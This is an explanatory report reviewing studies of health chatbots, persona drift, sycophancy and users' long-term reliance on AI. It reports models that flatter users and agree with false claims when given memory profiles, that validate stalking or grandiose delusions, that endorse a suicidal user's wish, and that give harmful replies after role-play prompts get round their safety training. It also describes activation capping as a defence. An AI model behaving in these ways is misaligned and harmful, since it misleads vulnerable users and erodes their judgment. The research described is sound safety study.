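Two participants had the cinema scenario, which describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. They sent GPT-4o very similar messages, both describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but they also note that only the person who got the correct advice said the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the other participant had left out perhaps the most important word in the scenario.

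That doesn't excuse the reply, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is an emergency. A doctor who heard those symptoms would ask how the headache started, and the model could have done the same. The person left out a detail and the model didn't ask for it, so it would be hard to assign the error to just one of them.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

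Bean and colleagues tested chatbots on medical exam questions and on simulated patients. A company about to launch a health chatbot would probably use the first test, and perhaps the second.

The exam questions were 236 items from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models mostly passed the usual threshold of 60%, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

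GPT-4o played the simulated patients, each of whom consulted one of the three models. It was given the scenario and told to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs were right about the course of action or all ten were wrong.

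A simulation that scores too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find difficult. The researchers tested this with a regression, in which a slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients do ten points better on one scenario than on another, real people do too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action, a weak relationship, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios for each model, these estimates are imprecise and could have missed a modest relationship. But a developer who used the simulation to find the dangerous scenarios would have learned very little.

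The same problem arises outside medicine. Someone asking an open chat about a tax return or an eviction notice may also not know which facts matter, and also has to choose among the suggestions. The size of the loss will differ between fields, and nobody can infer it from the model's exam results. An operator who wants to know how well people will do with an open chat has to include people in at least some tests.

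### Older models and borrowed symptoms

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. They describe their results as a lower bound on performance and say it's unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs with a person. A *Publisher Correction* to the paper concerns only the axis labels of a figure.

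The evidence on newer models comes mostly from tests without lay users. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, with ten attempts at each. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. In January 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, with 960 mock scenarios. It failed to direct users to medical attention in more than half of the emergencies (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*). The researchers typed the cases themselves, so these failures can't be due to lay users leaving things out. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

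Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* repeats the UK experiment more closely. The trial, which had 6,360 participants, compared DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't appear to be public yet.

A more serious weakness of the experiment is that participants acted out somebody else's illness, which could bias the results in either direction. Real patients might do better because they can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and they have far more reason to take care than someone earning £2.25. But they have to notice their symptoms and put them into words, possibly while frightened, whereas the participants read descriptions written by doctors. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions, so the results might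 differ for rare ones.

### When the system asks the questions

Doctors take a history by asking when a symptom started, where it is, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse, so they don't have to wait for patients to volunteer the right details. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), the American Academy of Family Physicians' response to the UK study, concluded that chatbots need to get much better at asking such questions.

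The best test of this idea used people's own symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Google ran in its Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. Google randomly assigned users to one of five versions of an assistant built on the Gemini model, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation.

One version worked like an open chat, in which the user decided what to mention. Two others took a standard medical history, one with a fixed set of questions and the other with the option to skip questions that didn't apply. The last two chose their own questions but had to keep the conversation going for several turns. One of them showed possible diagnoses along the way, and the other showed them only at the end.

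An answer counted as correct if the assistant's top five diagnoses included the one the person reported getting from a healthcare provider. All four versions that asked questions beat the open chat. The two that took a standard history reached 77.5% accuracy and the two that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average gain over open chat was 27.6%, which puts open chat at roughly 59% if the gain is relative, or 47% if it is in percentage points.

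The benefit therefore seems to come more from making the model ask questions before it concludes than from the exact questions it asks. A plain form may do nearly as well. Another 1,509 people, from a general survey panel, reported their symptoms in a structured questionnaire, with no conversation. The assistant's top five diagnoses included the right one for 72.6% of them, compared with 77.7% in the Fitbit study. The two groups had different illnesses, so this isn't a fair comparison of a form with a chat.

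The experiment also partly answers the objection about acting, since the questions wouldn't have helped unless people with real symptoms also left out useful information. The experiment's main weakness is its measure of success. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and clinicians evaluated 517 of those cases. Some people already had their diagnosis before the chat, which may have made their descriptions unusually informative. The researchers also removed conversations with too little information for any plausible diagnosis. If open chat produced more of these conversations, the comparison understates the benefit of asking questions.

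People may also overlook a chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four small studies used to develop a question-asking chatbot at Google. In the first, all ten participants answered the chatbot's questions, and eight preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before giving an answer. In the second, the chatbot put its questions in the middle or at the end of long replies, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. One took them for "rhetorical questions". The researchers eventually moved the answer into a separate column so that the questions stood alone in the chat.

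In the last study, 130 people tried this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own health questions. The new chatbot asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. Participants found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The study did not check whether the answers were right.

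Relative to experts, models may also be worse at interviewing than at diagnosing. *MentalHospital* (2026) had 12 models, 8 experts and 14 medical trainees interview simulated psychiatric patients. The best model scored 3.72 for interviewing, compared with 4.25 for the experts, but the best models beat the experts on diagnostic rigour by 3.14 to 2.54. This is an argument for giving a model a fixed list of questions, because letting it choose its own relies on its weaker skill.

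### Using the answer

Guided questioning has not yet closed the gap found in the UK study. It helps the model produce a better list of diagnoses, but the largest loss in that study came later, when people drew their own conclusions from the model's answers. Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list but did not assess what participants understood or did next. Their assistant also showed people several possible diagnoses, the kind of answer that the UK participants had trouble using.

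A German trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked at this last step alone. Its 600 participants read a description of a real patient's symptoms and judged whether the case needed emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks a series of set questions, and could change their answers. The researchers had obtained the advice themselves and had given ChatGPT the full description, so participants had no chance to leave out symptoms.

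ChatGPT's advice still made no difference. Participants were right 54.8% of the time before reading it and 54.2% afterwards. With Ada's advice, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Since participants only read the result, Ada's questions can't have helped them directly. Its advice may have been more accurate or easier to follow, but the trial can't separate these explanations. The team's interviews alongside the trial suggest that trust may also have mattered, because some people considered an approved medical app more reliable than ChatGPT.

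The researchers chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests, and many symptom checkers are much worse. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that such apps recommended the right level of care between 11.5% and 90.0% of the time. Language models ranged from 57.8% to 76.0%, and laypeople without help from 47.3% to 62.4%. A poor questionnaire can therefore give worse advice than an open chat.

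## How a model's behaviour shifts during long open conversations

A model's behaviour can change during open conversations that run for hours or resume every evening. Its tone may become more intimate, it may agree more readily, and it may miss a danger that it would have caught in its first reply. Persona drift is the gradual movement of a model away from its trained assistant character. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes answers less accurate, can grow in the same conversations.

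### The feedback loop

A shift in one of the model's replies can carry over into the next, because its earlier replies are part of its input. Suppose a patient on a pharmacy's health page writes that her doctor never listens, and the model warmly takes her side. Having that reply in the conversation makes another like it slightly more likely. The reply may also lead the patient to write something more personal or more extreme, which shifts the model's replies further.

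A simple formula shows how such a loop can level off or run away. Let x be the distance of a reply from the model's normal behaviour, s the push from each new message, and k the share of the previous shift that carries over:

x (next reply) = k · x (previous reply) + s

Suppose each user message pushes the model's behaviour by an amount s, and k times the previous turn's shift carries over. If k is below 1, the shift levels off at s / (1 − k). With s = 1 and k = 0.5, it approaches 2 and reaches 1.75 after three turns. With s = 1 and k = 0.9, it approaches 10 but reaches only about 6.5 after ten turns. If k is 1 or more, the shift keeps growing. Real conversations are less regular, mainly because the user's push changes in response to the replies. Still, a shift that appears at once and then stays level suggests a small k, and one that builds over many turns suggests either a large k or a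 user who pushes harder each time.

The operator's instructions may also lose influence as the conversation grows. A 200-word system prompt makes up half the context after 200 words of chat, but only 1% after 20,000. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies of this effect. In one, models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, and the researchers suspected models give the system prompt less weight as other text accumulates.

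### Finding the assistant inside the model

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the assistant character in a model's internal calculations. For each token a model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for the assistant's position in that space.

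The researchers used three models with published weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 replies per role. Another model checked whether the role-play had worked. The researchers averaged the activations over the successful replies to get a point for each role, and used answers to the same questions without a role to get a point for the default assistant.

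The Assistant Axis is the direction v that leads from the average role to the default assistant:

v = average activations as the assistant − average activations over all fully played roles

To see how assistant-like a reply is, the researchers project its activations onto this direction:

position of a reply = average of h · v over all its tokens

Here h is the list of activations for one token, and h · v is larger the further h extends in the direction of v. Lu and colleagues calculated the position along v for each turn, so they could plot a conversation as a line that stays level or falls.

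The researchers also found the axis when they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, evaluators and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and similar figures towards the other.

Pushing the activations along the axis changed what the models wrote, which is evidence that the direction affects behaviour rather than merely correlating with it. When told to be an economist, Qwen normally wrote that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the assistant end, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Llama switched from the assistant to other characters most readily, whether human or non-human. Gemma mostly took on non-human characters, while Qwen tended to describe a made-up human life as its own. A very strong push made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, theatrical prose.

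### Drift depends on the subject

Lu and colleagues then had three stronger models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, the kind of emotional problems people take to a therapist, and philosophical discussion about AI.

The models moved slightly during coding and writing but stayed within the assistant's normal range, whereas they drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, although nobody was trying to break the models' safety training.

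The researchers also sorted the user messages by the replies that followed. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model close to the assistant end. The model moved away from it when users demanded that it reflect on its own nature or describe what its experience feels like, asked it to write in a particular voice, or made emotional disclosures. Creative writing can therefore cause drift, even though the writing conversations as a whole were stable.

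The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. The model's own carry-over in the formula therefore seems fairly small. The feedback loop may work largely through the user, whose next message depends on the model's reply.

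Drift is also reversible. In one test, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and the model moved back towards the assistant end. When the user next asked for a fake passport, the model refused in half of the runs.

### Harmful replies and a cap on drift

To test whether distance from the assistant makes harmful replies more likely, the same researchers built two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played a role and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests, such as a question about running a ransomware attack. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends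 on the role. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

This test used role prompts to move the model, so it doesn't establish how dangerous a therapy-like conversation becomes after drifting the same distance. The evidence on that point is a handful of staged conversations. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". In another, a simulated user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. Each model's position on the axis had fallen during the conversation. These examples show that such failures can happen, but the researchers selected them, so they can't be used to estimate how often the failures occur.

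Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. During each calculation, the software replaces the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed, so the cap works as a floor despite its name. If τ is 10 and a token's position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the software adds three units of v, which brings the position back to 10 because v is scaled to length 1. The researchers set τ at about the average position of the default assistant and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

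The cap cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to get around safety training, without lowering the combined score on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. These prompts had worked 65 to 89% of the time on the uncapped models, so many still succeeded with the cap. No one has measured the reduction for conversations that drift naturally, but when the researchers replayed the staged conversations with the cap, Qwen no longer supported the delusion and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. A pharmacy that uses a model through an API can't apply the cap itself, because it has no access to the activations.

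### Coding sessions of a thousand turns

Coding agent sessions often run longer than fifteen turns. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with between 28 and 2,484 user turns each. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. A typical assistant says it has no preferences, while a drifted one might answer "Python". A judge model rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

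The main comparison ran 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns. Seventeen scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Text from an unrelated coding session caused a similar shift, so the kind of content seems to matter more than the length or the particular history.

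The measured size of the shift depends on which model scores it. Five judge models disagreed even about its average direction across all the sessions, though they agreed on which models shifted more. Simple counts of hedging phrases and expressive words, which don't rely on a judge, suggest that a shift does occur. The consequences were much milder than in the emotional conversations. Some models wrote longer answers in ordinary chat or ignored a required format, but their next step in the coding task got no worse. A model's manner can change early in a long coding session and then remain stable, while an emotional conversation can go wrong within 15 turns.

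### Where conversations settle

If the loop levels off, each model should have a typical end point. Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such end points in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* by having models debate 20 controversial topics with one another for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated, they ended in a similar style across topics, and that style differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, commented a lot on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 stayed combative. The pattern also appeared when the copies discussed the topics without assigned sides.

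When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to its own copy. Some models moved further towards their partners than others. On a scale from 0, where a model ends as it would have with its own copy, to 1, where it ends as its partner would have with its own copy, Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Specific habits also spread. Models became more flattering when they talked to GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5, which suggests that a chat partner's manner can shape a model's replies even without any instruction to imitate it.

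The best-known example of where such conversations end up comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, at least 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. This may have happened because each copy answered the other's positive tone with a slightly stronger one. In the discussions Ko and Geiping ran, however, opinions settled at a level typical of the model and did not become steadily more extreme. These experiments had no human participant. A person who gets bored, changes the subject or objects would interrupt the pattern, but one who returns the model's tone might not.

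### Agreement, history and stored memory

Several studies have tested how earlier conversation affects sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a claim that may or may not deserve agreement. They sent these to 14 models, varying the material that came before each message, and counted how often the models failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

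| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, maths and coding questions | −1.45 |
| 32,000 tokens that include personal conversation | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| One-paragraph profile of the user, then the science text | +2.42 |
| One-paragraph profile of the user, then the user's own conversation | +3.53 |
| One-paragraph profile of the user, directly before the message | +6.97 |

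Length alone made the models slightly less sycophantic, but personal conversation made them more sycophantic, even when it came from a different invented user. The largest effect came from a single paragraph about the user in an otherwise empty context, like the notes a memory feature inserts at the start of a new chat. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

The user's attitude mattered more than any of this. Without any added material, the models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases where the message signalled that the user didn't want disagreement, compared with 14% where the user seemed open to it. A patient who grows more certain over weeks may therefore meet less disagreement at a time when she needs more of it.

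The researchers wrote all the material in advance, so their experiment doesn't capture how a model reacts to its own growing agreement. This reaction could make the effect larger in a live conversation. Ko and Geiping review a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which errors caused by sycophancy compounded over several turns.

Jain, Park and colleagues used both real users' histories and synthetic ones in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). Memory profiles raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised agreement by 25%, while the profile made no significant difference. Neither changed GPT-5.1's agreement significantly. The models also moved towards a user's political views, but only when they could infer those views correctly.

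Models can agree with users who haven't asked for agreement. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs neutral questions with stored memories that contain plainly false or extreme beliefs, or a claim to expertise. It describes models that echo the remembered belief, flatter the user's self-image or defer to the supposed expert.

### Safeguards in long chats

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI published no failure rate, but its account is direct evidence from a widely used product, whereas most of the research relies on simulated users.

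Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported a week later that OpenAI was starting to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. By late October the company had also retrained the default model and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the new models were over 95% reliable on long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures.

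Some of OpenAI's tests target the feedback loop directly. The hardest tests in its GPT-5.1 system card are mostly very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. To pass, a model has to avoid continuing the pattern of bad replies.

Later changes to ChatGPT addressed warning signs spread over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many failures remain.

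The most detailed recent figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August. They come from tests in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies and tries to draw out bad ones. Each score is the share of the model's messages that comply with the safety policy.

| Model | Self-harm | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
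| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 96.7% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 90.1% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 91.1% | 96.5% | 97.7% |

The share of replies that broke the self-harm policy tripled from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with Sol. At the higher rate, a conversation with 20 replies would contain about two violations. OpenAI calls the increase statistically significant but did not see more bad replies in its trials with real users, and it is investigating the discrepancy. The tests are deliberately hard, so the figures don't estimate how often ordinary chats fail. The figures are also averages over whole conversations, so they can't show whether late replies are worse than early ones.

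In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains in tests where the danger is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. Safety in sensitive conversations has thus improved a great deal since 2025, but an update can still undo part of that progress.

### From open models to current products

The models in the Assistant Axis experiments date from 2024 and 2025, were not among the strongest even then, and did no extended reasoning before replying. The effects are probably different in size in current products, which also have classifiers and routing around the model. The influence of a conversation's subject is more likely to carry over, since OpenAI still concentrates its tests on emotional conversations and still finds failures there.

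Newer models aren't always more stable. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, the user profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini and by only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. But when Ding and colleagues extended their coding study in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, more than any model in the original comparison, while GPT-6 barely shifted. Operators can't infer a model's stability from its release date or maker, so they have to test the version they plan to use and retest after each update.

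### What a fresh context prevents

Many structured products start each call with a fresh context containing only the instructions and the current input. This removes some causes of drift but not others.

| Cause of the shift | Effect of a fresh context |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier replies | Removes it |
| A system prompt that fades behind a long conversation | Removes it |
| An emotional or probing message in the current input | No effect |
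| A stored profile of the user | No effect, unless the software leaves the profile out |
| Danger signs in earlier messages | Hides them from the model |

On the pharmacy's refill page, yesterday's note can't influence today's. But if the page has a comment box that the model answers, a single distressed comment could still move the reply away from the assistant's usual behaviour, because the latest message influences the reply so strongly. Adding a memory feature would recreate the condition that produced the most sycophancy.

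Shortening a conversation's history does not have the same effect as starting a new conversation. Coding agents regularly replace a long history with a summary, but Ding and colleagues found that this changed the drift by only 0.03 points on average across 169 summaries. A reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted once, restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models. It is short enough to be practical for products that need the history, although its effect on emotional conversations is untested.

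A health chat probably needs the history. If a patient mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks about the lethal dose of a medicine on Thursday, a model with a fresh context has only the question about the dose. OpenAI addresses this with short factual notes about earlier danger signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. A designer can similarly pass on the warning without the rest of the conversation.

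## How open-ended use affects users over weeks and months

Months of conversation with a model can change the user even if the model's replies never drift. Suppose a patient asks the chatbot on a pharmacy's health page whether her headaches could be serious. It gives a sensible answer and explains when to see a doctor. She asks again most evenings, and every answer is as good as the first. Two months later, she consults the chatbot before taking a painkiller, no longer talks to her sister about her health, and keeps putting off seeing a doctor. Reviewing the replies one at a time would not reveal these changes.

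The harm from open-ended use over weeks and months lies in how a user's life changes. Reliance means coming to need the model for things she used to manage without it, and attachment means an emotional bond with it. A false belief can also build up gradually if each conversation adds a detail to it. OpenAI calls recognising "risk that only becomes clear over time" a difficult, long-term challenge. These harms are less likely to develop on a prescription refill page, because the patient has no reason to come back until she runs out of tablets.

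### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, that tested whether the kind of conversation affects users' psychosocial outcomes. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one kind of conversation (open-ended, set personal topics or set non-personal topics) and one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice), which made nine groups. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day.

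The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, although the conversations differed between groups.

An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported differences by conversation type. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence. Non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so these differences are poor grounds for choosing one kind of conversation over another.

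People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also talk to a chatbot more, and an event such as a breakup could cause both loneliness and heavy use.

Every group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it. It may also have missed modest differences between the conversation types. A standard approximation gives the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting:

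smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n)

Here n is the number of people in each group, and the result is in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. With about 327 people per conversation type, the formula gives 0.22. Adjusting for participants' starting scores would lower that figure, but the trial could still easily have missed a difference of 0.1.

### A month of assigned personal conversations

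A larger trial in France did include people who were not told to use a chatbot. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants.

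The people assigned to daily conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and their mood became more depressed. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their conversations with the AI as pleasant.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the analysis plan written before the trial, set out opposing predictions. Talking to an AI might help people work through their concerns, or it might keep them dwelling on their problems. It might also give them the confidence to see other people, or it might replace some of their contact with them. The results fit the pessimistic prediction in both cases, though they don't prove that rumination or replacement was the cause.

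When people describe a conflict, the AI may take their side and strengthen a grievance they would otherwise have resolved. Guyot (2026) reports in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge their assistants can inflame personal tensions by giving overly categorical advice. Nearly 15% of ChatGPT conversations concern life advice, so even a slight tendency to do this could affect many relationships.

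The main weakness of the French trial is that the control group had no comparable task. Thinking about one's feelings and worries every day for a month might lower mood even with a paper diary, and the design can't separate that effect from the effect of the AI. The researchers also couldn't see the conversations and relied on participants to report how often they had them.

The effects may also be small. With the planned 4,000 people per group, the formula above gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. If answers on a loneliness scale from 0 to 10 had a standard deviation of 2.5, the trial could detect an average change as small as 0.15 points. Few people would notice such a change in themselves, though it could matter across a large population.

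The French and American results are compatible. Daily personal conversations can leave people slightly worse off than their usual routine would, even if personal and open-ended conversations have similar effects among chatbot users.

### How often the signs appear in real conversations

Because participants in trials have agreed to take part, trials don't measure how common reliance or delusion is among ordinary users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated this from ChatGPT traffic. It counted signs of emotional reliance, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships or obligations, and signs of psychosis or mania.

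In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own moral judgment, or lead the user to act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually can't show what the person went on to believe or do. They separately counted conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief or taken an action they regretted. They also recorded conditions that might make harm more likely, such as attachment, reliance and vulnerability.

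| Sign | Counted among | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Users active in a week | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Messages | 0.03% | OpenAI |
| Possible psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% | OpenAI |
| Possible psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% | OpenAI |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Conversations | 0.076% | Sharma and colleagues |
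| Apparent adoption of a distorted belief | Conversations | 0.048% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Apparent action against the user's own values | Conversations | 0.018% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Moderate or severe reliance | Conversations | about 0.26% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Moderate or severe attachment | Conversations | about 0.28% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | Conversations | about 0.3% | Sharma and colleagues |

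The rates for reliance and attachment come from dividing the 3,850 and 4,150 conversations that the researchers analysed under those headings by 1.5 million.

Small percentages can still represent many people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI's figure for attachment works out as follows:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people in a week

The same calculation for possible psychosis or mania gives 560,000 people. Some people may appear in both groups, so the two numbers shouldn't be added. A weekly figure is also a poor guide to the yearly total. For attachment, the yearly total would stay near 1.2 million if the same people showed signs every week, but would be much higher if different people did.

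Signs of attachment are harder to find in individual messages. In OpenAI's figures, the share of messages that show attachment is only a fifth of the share of users who do. If attached users send as many messages as everyone else, about four in five of their messages show no sign of it, and the proportion is higher if they send more. A filter that checks one message at a time would therefore miss most of their messages.

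Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 700 out of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 700 real cases. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a model's reply was desirable.

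Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify the conversations so that people didn't have to read private chats. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That standard is lenient because the scale has only four levels, and a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate". The first automatic screen also removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The rates are therefore better treated as rough estimates than as precise measurements.

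Risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 5% on health and wellness and less than 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which kept the overall average low. The pharmacy's health page would have a much riskier mix of subjects than a general assistant.

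### False beliefs and borrowed decisions

The same study describes one group of these conversations in which users first suspected that somebody was watching them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and the suspicions grew into elaborate accounts of organised stalking. In another group, Claude agreed with users who came to see themselves as prophets or divine beings.

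Most conversations that could distort a user's view of reality became more extreme as they went on. Claude rarely invented the story and much more often validated a claim the user had brought, and the user then built on the answer. This resembles the feedback loop behind persona drift and sycophancy, except that the user's beliefs shift as well as the model's replies. Some users acted on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending accusing messages, and most of them showed no regret.

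Users who delegated personal decisions usually followed a steadier pattern. They asked what to do or say, followed the answer and returned for the next instruction. In one group of conversations about dating, Claude wrote complete messages, including the emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. The researchers are concerned about words or decisions that the person would not stand behind, and some users did say afterwards that a message "wasn't me". Asking for help with a difficult message is ordinary, and the researchers don't treat deference or a lost skill as harmful in itself.

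In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. This was true even when the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgment, and in those conversations they often expressed regret. These ratings, like the pleasant conversations in the French trial, suggest that an operator who tracks satisfaction could miss the harm.

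Developers often train models partly on predictions of which reply people will prefer, so this preference could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one such prediction system on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit bad replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the system did not strongly reward such answers or discourage them.

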